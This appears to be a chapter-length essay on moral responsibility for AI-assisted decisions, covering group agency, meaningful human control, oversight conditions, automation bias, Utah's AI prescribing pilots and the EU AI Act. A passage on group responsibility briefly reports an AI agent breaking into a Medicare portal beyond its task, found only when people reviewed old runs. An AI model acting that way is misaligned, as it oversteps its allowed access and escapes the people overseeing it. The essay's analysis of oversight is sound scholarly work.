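In the Tesla case, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to the company. Courts can do this because the law treats companies as persons. That does not show that a company can deserve blame as a person can, though many philosophers think it can. If they are right, the hospital itself might be to blame for what happened to Ms Ortiz, even if its software cannot be blamed and none of its staff did anything very wrong.

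### Views that belong to a group

A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company, that has aims and acts on them as one agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out an influential account of group agency in 2011. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that an agent of any kind must meet three conditions: it must have states that represent how things are, as beliefs do, it must have states that set goals, as desires do, and it must be able to act on them. Companies, courts, universities and nation states can meet these conditions. The pedestrians on a street do not meet them, and in List's view workers on strike do not either, because each worker remains a separate agent even though they act together.

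List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that we have provisional reason to believe in whatever our best explanations require. This is a reply to sceptics who say that "the company wants higher profits" is only shorthand for what its managers want.

List and Pettit also give a more formal argument. A panel that takes a majority vote on every question can contradict itself, as the three doctors discussing Mr Hale did in an earlier example. One solution is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. Suppose the hospital's policy is that Mr Hale should lose first place if and only if the answers to three questions are all yes.

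| | Did he mean his refusal? | Is the bed of little use to him without ventilation? | Would Ms Ortiz gain much from it? | Should he lose first place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel's views are consistent, but every member rejects its conclusion. List and Pettit show more generally that a group usually cannot keep its views consistent if it forms its view on each question only from what its members think about that question. If the panel's conclusion is wrong, it is hard to say which doctor made the mistake.

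### When a group is fit to be blamed

On List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it is a moral agent and meets the control and knowledge conditions. A moral agent, for List, can judge which of its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. Merely being an agent is not enough for responsibility, since dogs are agents too. An entity meets the knowledge condition if it has reasonable access to the relevant information.

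Well-organised companies can be moral agents in this sense thanks to their ethics committees and compliance departments. Pettit calls such a company "conversable" because outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and expect reasons in return.

Pettit's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Blaming the company would make up this shortfall in responsibility. List warns that this is not by itself a reason to blame the company, because blaming a hurricane would make up a shortfall too. The company must also meet the conditions for being responsible.

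The hospital probably does. It has less excuse than Dr Lind for not knowing that Mr Hale had refused ventilation, because one of its own nurses heard him say so. The hospital therefore had reasonable access to the fact, and could be to blame for having no reliable way to pass such remarks on to the doctor who assigns the bed.

### Companies as a kind of artificial intelligence

List points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and can do great harm. He suggests that a company is an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. If companies can be responsible, he argues, AI systems could in principle be responsible too, although he did not think existing ones were.

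List acknowledges a weak point in the comparison. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because the people in it can, and an AI system has no people in it. List replies that engineers might produce the same ability by other means. That is possible, but if the means are different, the existence of responsible companies is not much evidence that engineers will succeed.

List's practical proposal does not depend on their success. He argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes full responsibility for what they do. Assets or insurance would back this responsibility. Where that is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators. Somebody would have to accept liability for the results before the hospital let software fill beds overnight,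 and could not later escape it by saying "the algorithm did it". This arrangement can transfer the duty to pay, but not guilt.

### Groups with AI members

A company's dependence on its people matters more once AI systems take over some of their jobs. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, a 2025 article in the journal Philosophies, argues that people and AI systems can form one collective agent without sharing any conscious experience. To do so, they must have aligned goals, complementary abilities and a stable way of working together. Dr Lind and the ranking system have complementary abilities, but their goals may not be aligned, because the system sorts patients by chance of survival and Dr Lind may want to save as many lives as possible.

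In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox (2024) asks when a group with both human and AI members can be culpable. He begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many people contributed, but some had only small roles or did not fully understand the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks the British state may be the only agent fully culpable for the harm.

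Storrs-Fox holds that the state can be culpable because it can grasp moral matters through its human members. Adding AI members does not remove that grasp. But an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral grasp to that act, and Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

In the original bed case, Dr Lind approved the ranking, so the hospital could have used its moral grasp in making the choice. When the software fills beds overnight, nobody considers Ms Ortiz, and the hospital may not be culpable for passing her over. This seems to encourage removing people from decisions to avoid blame. Storrs-Fox answers that regulators and managers should make sure people are in the right places. One could add that the hospital is still culpable for deciding to leave the ward to software, if that was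 reckless.

Storrs-Fox does not specify which roles people must fill. He returned to the subject in a July 2025 talk, "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", according to the agenda of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

Storrs-Fox argues that the human members alone may not form a group agent that could be blamed instead of the whole group. A company's left-handed employees, for example, have no goals as a group and do nothing together except as part of the company. They would not become an agent if AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees. This argument is convincing for a company that relies on AI throughout, but less so for the hospital. Its staff presumably ran it together before it bought the ranking system, and they could still do so without it.

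A research project at Aarhus University in Denmark, *Hybrid Agency and Moral Responsibility*, starts from a similar idea. Its description gives the example of an AI system that misses a tumour after altering its own algorithm, through no fault of the doctor or the developer. The project's hypothesis is that organisations are morally responsible for what their AI members do in much the same way as companies are for what their employees do. Knudsen, one of the project's leaders, argues in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* that a group can be responsible even if it lacks some of the capacities of a fully formed agent. If so, Storrs-Fox's requirement may be too strict.

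OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows how the two proposals differ. If AI agents are like employees, OpenAI is responsible for the break-in because its agent did it while working for the company. On Storrs-Fox's account, it also matters whether people at OpenAI contributed enough to the break-in, which is doubtful if they only discovered it when they reviewed old runs. Under both proposals, we can blame the company for the delay in telling Australia, because people made that decision.

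The comparison with employees is imperfect because an employee can usually understand what was wrong with an act and share the blame for it. But List reports a reviewer's suggestion that a company could be legally liable when its AI system acts unreasonably in the company's service, whether or not the system understands moral reasons, because negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard.

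### Whether the members carry all of it

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the moral agency of companies and states as still contested. The Finnish philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who are among the best-known opponents of the idea, deny that groups or robots can be responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that the members of a group create it for their own purposes and choose how it makes decisions. If it reaches conclusions that none of them shares, as the panel did, it does so because they wanted a group that works this way. The group also acts only through members who know what they are doing and control their own contributions. It is therefore a subordinate agent, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible in its own right.

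This describes a small partnership better than a hospital, where most of the staff had no say in the procedures. Controlling your own contribution, as the nurse did, is also different from controlling the result. If only members can be responsible, part of the responsibility for a disaster like the ferry's may belong to nobody.

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots is different, because a robot can eventually act without continuous human control and a group cannot. They use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed, and she now has Ann's values and is just as happy with them. Ann is autonomous but Beth is not, because of how Beth came to have her values. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot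 is in Beth's position, because even a robot that learns needs an initial goal, such as a reward to maximise, which engineers give it and it cannot get rid of.

People also start life with desires they did not choose and may be unable to lose, such as the desire to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to an upbringing. Whether that is true of a particular system seems to depend on how much later experience can change its goals.

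*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) adds that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either, and it argues against the idea that groups of people and machines can be responsible. The point about partial responsibility does not affect Storrs-Fox, who gives the AI members no share of the blame and blames the group because of what its human members make it capable of. The paper's general argument about groups does threaten his view.

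Porter and colleagues take a middle position. They treat institutions as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the moral agency of the people in them. On this view, we can say that a hospital is to blame as long as we could in principle restate the charge as one about its staff.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people each contributed a little. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that AI responsibility gaps are really either this problem or the problem of collective agency, depending on what kind of agency we think AI systems have.

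That is plausible for the original bed case, since a paper form with no space for refusals could have led to the same mistake, with the blame spread over similar people. It is less plausible for the overnight system that learned to favour patients with short notes. The problem of many hands usually involves small faults that add up, but in the overnight case we assumed that nobody at the company or the hospital was at fault.

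Braham and van Hees (2017), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish two ways collective decisions make responsibility hard to assign. In a void, nobody is responsible for the outcome. In fragmentation, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They show that in a large class of situations, a decision procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. The panel of doctors is an example of fragmentation. Doctors A and B are responsible for the finding that Mr Hale meant his refusal, A and C for the finding about ventilation, and B and C for the finding about Ms Ortiz. Giving one doctor the final say would make it easier to know whom to blame, but the hospital would lose the benefit of the others' judgement.

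### One extended person or two partners

Dr Lind and the ranking system need not form a group. Some philosophers think that a device can become part of a person's mind, as a notebook might for someone with a poor memory. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, use A[E] for a person whose abilities an AI device extends, and A+E for a collective of a person and a machine. In the first case the device is not autonomous, so there is only one agent. Their example is a taxi driver who navigates expertly with an app but could barely find the way without it.

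Such a device could change what someone is responsible for. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who cannot recognise other people's emotions and so often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions would make him responsible for how he treats people in those situations. They also imagine Jari, who buys a memory enhancer that sometimes gives him vivid memories of things that never happened. He then reasons from false beliefs, so it seems unfair to judge him as before. His responsibility depends largely on whether he chose the device knowing the risks.

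If Dr Lind uses the ranking as the driver uses the app, the decision about the bed is Dr Lind's alone, and a misleading ranking is like one of Jari's false memories. But the hospital chose the system, so it should bear some responsibility for the risks. The idea of an extended mind also fits the case badly because one program serves every doctor on the ward, and overnight it runs without any doctor whose mind it could extend.

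Telakivi and colleagues suggest treating a device as part of the agent when it makes moral agency possible, and as outside interference when it suppresses it. This makes sense for lasting abilities like Riku's, but if we applied it to single decisions, Dr Lind could take credit for every good ranking and disown every bad one.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm instead treats the person and the AI system as separate agents that act together under the person's supervision. On his view, we should assign responsibility as we do when people collaborate and one of them is in charge. Dr Lind would be like a consultant who signs off a trainee's plan and has to answer for it. Overnight, the supervisors would be the managers who set the system's task and could switch it off.

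Critics accept that AI systems can act under supervision but deny that this is collaboration. They think the person uses the system as an instrument, as a farmer uses a sheepdog. This disagreement makes little practical difference in the bed case. Today's ranking system, unlike a trainee, cannot share the consultant's blame, so on either view the family should question the same people.

### Whether blaming the group lets individuals off

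If the hospital is to blame, that alone is no reason to blame Dr Lind and the managers less. On Zimmerman's view, one agent's responsibility does not reduce another's, and Storrs-Fox wants to hold individuals responsible for their roles in the blood scandal as well as blaming the state.

According to List, however, members of a group are responsible for what it does only if they played one of three kinds of role.

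| Role | What the person did | Possible example in the bed case |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | Knowingly and willingly carried out the group's action | Dr Lind, who approved the ranking |
| Authorising | Permitted it, for example as a director or regulator | The managers who agreed to use the system |
| Design | Set up the structure that led to it | Whoever decided how patients' wishes reach the doctor |

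A hospital cleaner has none of these roles and shares none of the blame. The nurse does not fit neatly into the table either, because the nurse's possible fault was failing to pass something on. That is a reason to judge the nurse directly for the omission, without first asking what part it played in something the hospital did.

The greater danger is practical, because people who did nothing wrong may bear the consequences. A fine on a public hospital takes money from its patients, and a chief executive can apologise for other people's mistakes. After the report on infected blood, the prime minister and the head of NHS England apologised at once on behalf of the state and the health service. Such apologies acknowledge a collective wrong but may have no consequences for the people who committed it. List mentions another reviewer's suggestion that strict professional rules should bar people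 guilty of bad conduct from practising. A ban would be far too harsh for one unasked question on a busy morning. But even if the hospital admits that it had no proper way to record refusals, Ms Ortiz's family can still ask Dr Lind why nobody spoke to Mr Hale before giving him the bed.

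## When human approval of an AI decision carries responsibility

Dr Lind approved the ranking, but approval can involve very different amounts of scrutiny. One doctor might spend half an hour with both patients' records before agreeing. Another might have to click "approve" on forty rankings before breakfast, on a screen that shows only names and percentages. Both leave the same entry in the hospital's log, and a lawyer could use either entry to argue that a human made the decision. Each doctor's responsibility depends on what they could find out, what they could change and how long they had.

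### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of decisions to kill and responsible for them. Including a person in the process does not achieve this if the person only presses a button whenever a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human supervisor may achieve little when a system works far faster than people can. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

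A decision-making system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system includes the people and the screens as well as the software. We can test the condition by asking how the system would behave if the facts were different. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The bed decision fails a similar test. Mr Hale would have got the bed whether he had refused ventilation or asked for it, because nothing brought his wishes to Dr Lind's attention. If doctors on the ward always asked about ventilation before approving a ranking, the same software could be part of a system that passed.

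The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose an engineer at the company knows that the survival estimates assume ventilation, but thinks that answering for decisions is the doctors' job. Dr Lind accepts that job, but has had no training on the system and believes that the estimates already allow for what patients want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers and military commanders in much the same position, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

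On this theory, people can have meaningful control without approving each decision. Managers who understood the overnight system and accepted that they would answer for it could have such control while they slept, if the system responded to the right reasons. Control also does not make a decision good. A commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is in control of an unlawful attack and is to blame for it.

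The theory is less helpful about Dr Lind in particular. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody must first decide whose reasons the system should track. If the hospital's policy favours the best chance of survival and Dr Lind wants to save as many lives as possible, a system that follows the policy tracks the managers' reasons, not Dr Lind's. The system could then be under meaningful human control but not under Dr Lind's control.

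### What the person approving needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual overseer. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have:

- **causal power**, the ability to make a real difference to what happens;
- **epistemic access**, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what they could do about it;
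- **self-control**, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- **fitting intentions**, which means wanting to do the job properly.

An overseer is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions are necessary for good oversight but not for responsibility. For example, a racist who overrides a university's admissions software whenever it ranks people of colour highly is a terrible overseer, but is still fully responsible for the result.

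The table varies Dr Lind's situation to show how the conditions work.

| Dr Lind's situation | Condition that fails | Responsibility for giving Mr Hale the bed |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour to decide, both patients awake, free to reject the ranking | None, if Dr Lind could simply have asked | Full |
| Ten seconds before the system assigns the bed by itself | Epistemic access | Little, unless Dr Lind could have challenged the time limit earlier |
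| Plenty of time, but Mr Hale is now unconscious and nobody recorded his refusal | Epistemic access | None for missing the refusal, if Dr Lind made proper enquiries |
| Dr Lind rejects the ranking, but managers always reinstate it | Causal power | None, though Dr Lind may have a duty to protest |
| Dr Lind has been awake for 30 hours and could not get a replacement | Self-control | Reduced |
| Dr Lind reads about the refusal and ignores it to finish early | Fitting intentions | Full |

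If managers reinstate the ranking every time Dr Lind rejects it, rejection is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because it only seems to influence the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is another pseudo-option. An unattractive option can still be real. If every rejection means ten minutes of paperwork, Dr Lind can still reject a ranking and remains responsible for approving a bad one, but the hospital is also at fault for discouraging the right choice.

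In the first row, "epistemic access" is taken to include what Dr Lind should have known, as in the usual knowledge condition. Sterz and colleagues define it only as having sufficient knowledge, a definition that would excuse a doctor who never bothered to ask.

An overseer who fails a condition at the moment of decision may also be responsible for being in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If they skip the check and later cannot prevent a collision, they are responsible because they skipped it. If they did check, and reasonably relied on engineers who had been careless, the engineers are responsible. Similarly, a doctor who has worked under a ten-second limit for a year without complaint has less of an excuse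 than one who met it for the first time that morning. Designers must not make it unreasonably difficult to check beforehand.

### Agreeing with a wrong recommendation

Even an overseer with enough time and a real choice may accept what the system recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to attend to other things when a system rarely fails. If nothing goes wrong for months, people may stop checking altogether.

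A person's accuracy in reviewing an AI system's suggestions can depend heavily on whether those suggestions are right. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the system's suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

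A system can also mislead a doctor by agreeing with a mistake the doctor has already made. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that such "false confirmation" affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. Showing the system's reasoning did not reduce the problem much. The estimate is a share of all decisions, so it does not measure how often doctors follow wrong advice when they receive it.

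How often a doctor and a system are both wrong also depends on whether they tend to make mistakes in the same cases. Suppose Dr Lind and the system would each choose the wrong one of two patients in 20% of cases. They will both be wrong in 4% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but in 20% if their mistakes always coincide. Dr Lind and the system worked from the same record, so whatever was missing from it could mislead both of them. Their agreement about Mr Hale was therefore no evidence that the record was complete.

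Doctors may nevertheless want an AI system to confirm their own judgement. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 heart doctors and 20 patients about a program for ruling out heart disease. Eight doctors and 12 patients mentioned clarifying or verifying the doctor's own analysis as a benefit.

As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss showing doctors the system's output only after they have made up their own minds. This should make the doctor's view more independent, though it would not have revealed Mr Hale's refusal. Over-reliance also affects how we should divide the blame. If most doctors would accept a wrong ranking under the same conditions, the hospital that created those conditions bears more of the blame. But automation bias does not fully excuse a doctor who knows about it and has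 time to look at the record.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the technology and, often, the company behind it.

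On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over if necessary, was looking away. US investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and had recently reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators blamed Vasquez for being distracted by a mobile phone, but also Uber for failing to deal with the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

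Vasquez only partly fits the description of a crumple zone, because the brakes worked and nobody had forced her to look at a phone. Sterz and colleagues say that supervising self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and that this person lacks self-control in their sense. That would be a better excuse for daydreaming than for using a phone. The criminal process is easier to criticise for leaving out Uber than for including Vasquez. Uber had decided how many people would watch the road and what the car would do if they didn't, and Vasquez's fault does not reduce the company's.

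A hospital could create the same situation by requiring a doctor to sign forty rankings in too little time to check them properly. The doctor could then be blamed for mistakes that the review was unlikely to catch.

### Safer choices and less responsibility

Since people often oversee machines badly, a designer might prevent them from choosing dangerous options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects overseers' sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into difficulties such as bad weather. After each video, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

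In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated on a seven-point scale how morally responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

Participants with one permitted action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Over the first nine rounds, only participants with a single option were more accurate, and they also decided faster. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. The abstract says that ratings of the AI system did not change, but the results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six options.

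The gain in accuracy is unsurprising because, when the only available action was the right one, participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or failing to choose. Their score therefore reflects the accuracy of the simulated AI system and is a poor measure of their own judgement.

The result about responsibility is more interesting, because nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash by choosing differently. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, no participant had causal power over it. If participants were thinking mainly of that crash when they rated their responsibility, the appearance of a choice was enough to make them feel responsible. A company could exploit this by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. They suspect that the option to reject every action was also a pseudo-choice, because participants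 used it in no more than 50 of about 2,800 decisions.

Faas and colleagues see a conflict between safety and responsibility. Suppose the hospital's system chose the right patient in 95% of cases and doctors did in 85%. Locking in the system's choice would produce ten more correct decisions per hundred, but doctors would no longer be responsible for any of the decisions. Giving up that gain just to keep a doctor responsible would be as hard to defend as giving up a life-saving overnight system. The managers who locked the screen would still have to answer for doing so.

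But the lock would also stop a doctor from correcting the remaining five cases, including ones where the doctor had information that the system lacked. The drone experiment could not measure this drawback, because its AI system never blocked the right action in the first nine rounds. A hospital could instead block only choices that nobody could defend, such as ventilating a patient who has validly refused, and let doctors choose between patients. The experiment suggests that doctors would still feel responsible, but it gives no reason to expect better decisions, since participants with two options were no more accurate than those with six.

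Omeljančiuk and colleagues would prohibit "forced automation" in medicine and let clinicians keep the final authority. They add that a doctor who refuses without good reason to use a tool that reduces errors fails professionally. Doctors must therefore be ready to explain overriding a good system as well as approving a bad ranking.

### Prescriptions for acne in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement that reduces human review of an AI system as evidence about the system grows. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an app from Nolla Health can prescribe topical acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. It does not prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages.

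| Stage | What physicians review | Whether they can stop a bad prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians independently review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Yes |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the app has issued them | No, but they can correct it afterwards |
| 3 | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement | No, and they may never see it |

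ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different details, including a limit of 100 patients in the first stage and 500 in the second. To leave the first stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have blocked or passed to a doctor. That agreement rate may be inflated if physicians see the app's choice before they form their own view.

Throughout the pilot, every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, who is officially the prescriber. In the first stage, the reviewing physicians can meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for each prescription if they have enough time. In the third stage, if the app made 20 mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions, a random 10% sample would include only two of them on average. The named physician could still be responsible for supervising the app badly, for example by ignoring a rising number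 of complaints, but could hardly be to blame for a particular prescription they had never seen.

This physician could easily become a moral crumple zone. Utah's rules offer some protection, because the company must have insurance or cover claims itself, and may not broadly disclaim liability. The app must also return to full human review after a severe adverse event.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending an earlier pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members signed the board's letter. The state let the pilot continue but has since tightened its terms. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before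 moving to lighter review, whereas previously 250 in total were enough. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

That description is accurate, but it is a stronger objection when the harm cannot be undone, as with Ms Ortiz's death, than when a patient can stop using an unsuitable acne cream. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it is less willing to test a system when mistakes would cause more harm and be harder to undo, and it has kept emergency and acute care out of the pilots.

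### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, starting with the design of the system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for problems;
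- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. Overriding and stopping a system require causal power and self-control, while understanding it and interpreting its output require epistemic access. The list has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the law mainly concerns what people do. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital covered by these rules could not comply just by adding a signature box.

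The rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published in its Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list in Article 14 mentions a system's output but not its input. In the bed case, Dr Lind could have interpreted the ranking correctly, known about automation bias and had a working "reject" button, and still not have realised that the record contained nothing about Mr Hale's wishes. An on-screen note, "wishes about ventilation: not recorded", would probably have helped more.

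## How people assign blame between humans and AI

Laws can specify what a human overseer must be able to do, but not whom a family or a jury will blame when something goes wrong. Psychologists study how people assign blame by describing a mistake to them and asking them to rate everyone involved for blame.

### A mistake in a bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people to imagine a two-member team that processed loan applications. An internal investigation had found a mistake by the team, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made it. Some participants read that both members were human, and others read that one was an AI system. Participants then rated one human member's responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being that person.

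| Study and participants | Whom they judged | The mistake | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee | Falsified finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | Loans too big to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
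| 4 (601 people) | An employee | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The gap ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives both figures for the falsified finances). It was about as large for a filing error as for serious harm.

In the fourth study, working with an AI raised the scores participants gave both themselves and a stranger called Jo in the same position, but they still gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than Jo. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say it overrides people's tendency to excuse themselves.

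The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and so less free to have acted otherwise. In the second study, ratings of autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the type of teammate changed the scores, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. The third study found no sign that participants took responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth. In the fourth, participants rated the AI's mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong, well below a human colleague's, but these ratings did not explain how they assigned responsibility.

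The evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify the responsibility they had assigned. They also gave both answers on the same kind of slider, comparing the two teammates, but rated the teammate's mind separately on a seven-point scale. Answers in the same format tend to agree more closely, which gave autonomy an advantage over mind.

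All four studies used imagined cases in a bank, and the researchers did not preregister the studies (publish their predictions and planned analysis in advance). Participants could not use the sliders to blame the bank or the company that built the AI, or to answer "I can't tell". Since nobody knew who had made the mistake, a participant who gave a score of 65 might only have thought that the human had probably made it.

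### Cars with two drivers

Awad et al. (2020) used cases in which the cause was clear. In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a standby driver who should correct the main driver's errors, and either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for having caused the death, and most analyses combined the two ratings.

When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver, human or machine, far more than the other. When both made errors, they blamed the human more. The gap was 16.9 points in the first study and 17.5 in the second. It fell to 3.6 when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Stories that looked like real newspaper articles produced a gap of 10.7 points, but the gap was only 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction of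 the effect is therefore well supported, but the effect may be small in the general population.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average scores from the first study of 786 participants. The scores are for cases in which the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in.

| Main driver | Standby driver | Score for main driver | Score for standby driver |
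|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine's score was 10 to 15 points lower when the other driver was human, while a human's score hardly depended on whether the other driver was a machine. People therefore seem to have excused the machine without blaming the human much more. Nyilasy and colleagues could not have detected this because most of their sliders ran from one teammate to the other, so giving less responsibility to the AI automatically gave more to the human. Their method assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, which Zimmerman denies.

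Participants also gave some blame to people who had no control. In the second study, the occupant of a fully automated car that failed to swerve received a blame score of 32.6. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research suggesting that people blame such occupants partly because they expect them to foresee harm. But when a human drove an ordinary car into the pedestrian, the car and its maker scored 36.3. A score of about 30 may therefore mostly reflect participants' reluctance to answer zero.

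### When an AI reduces the human's share

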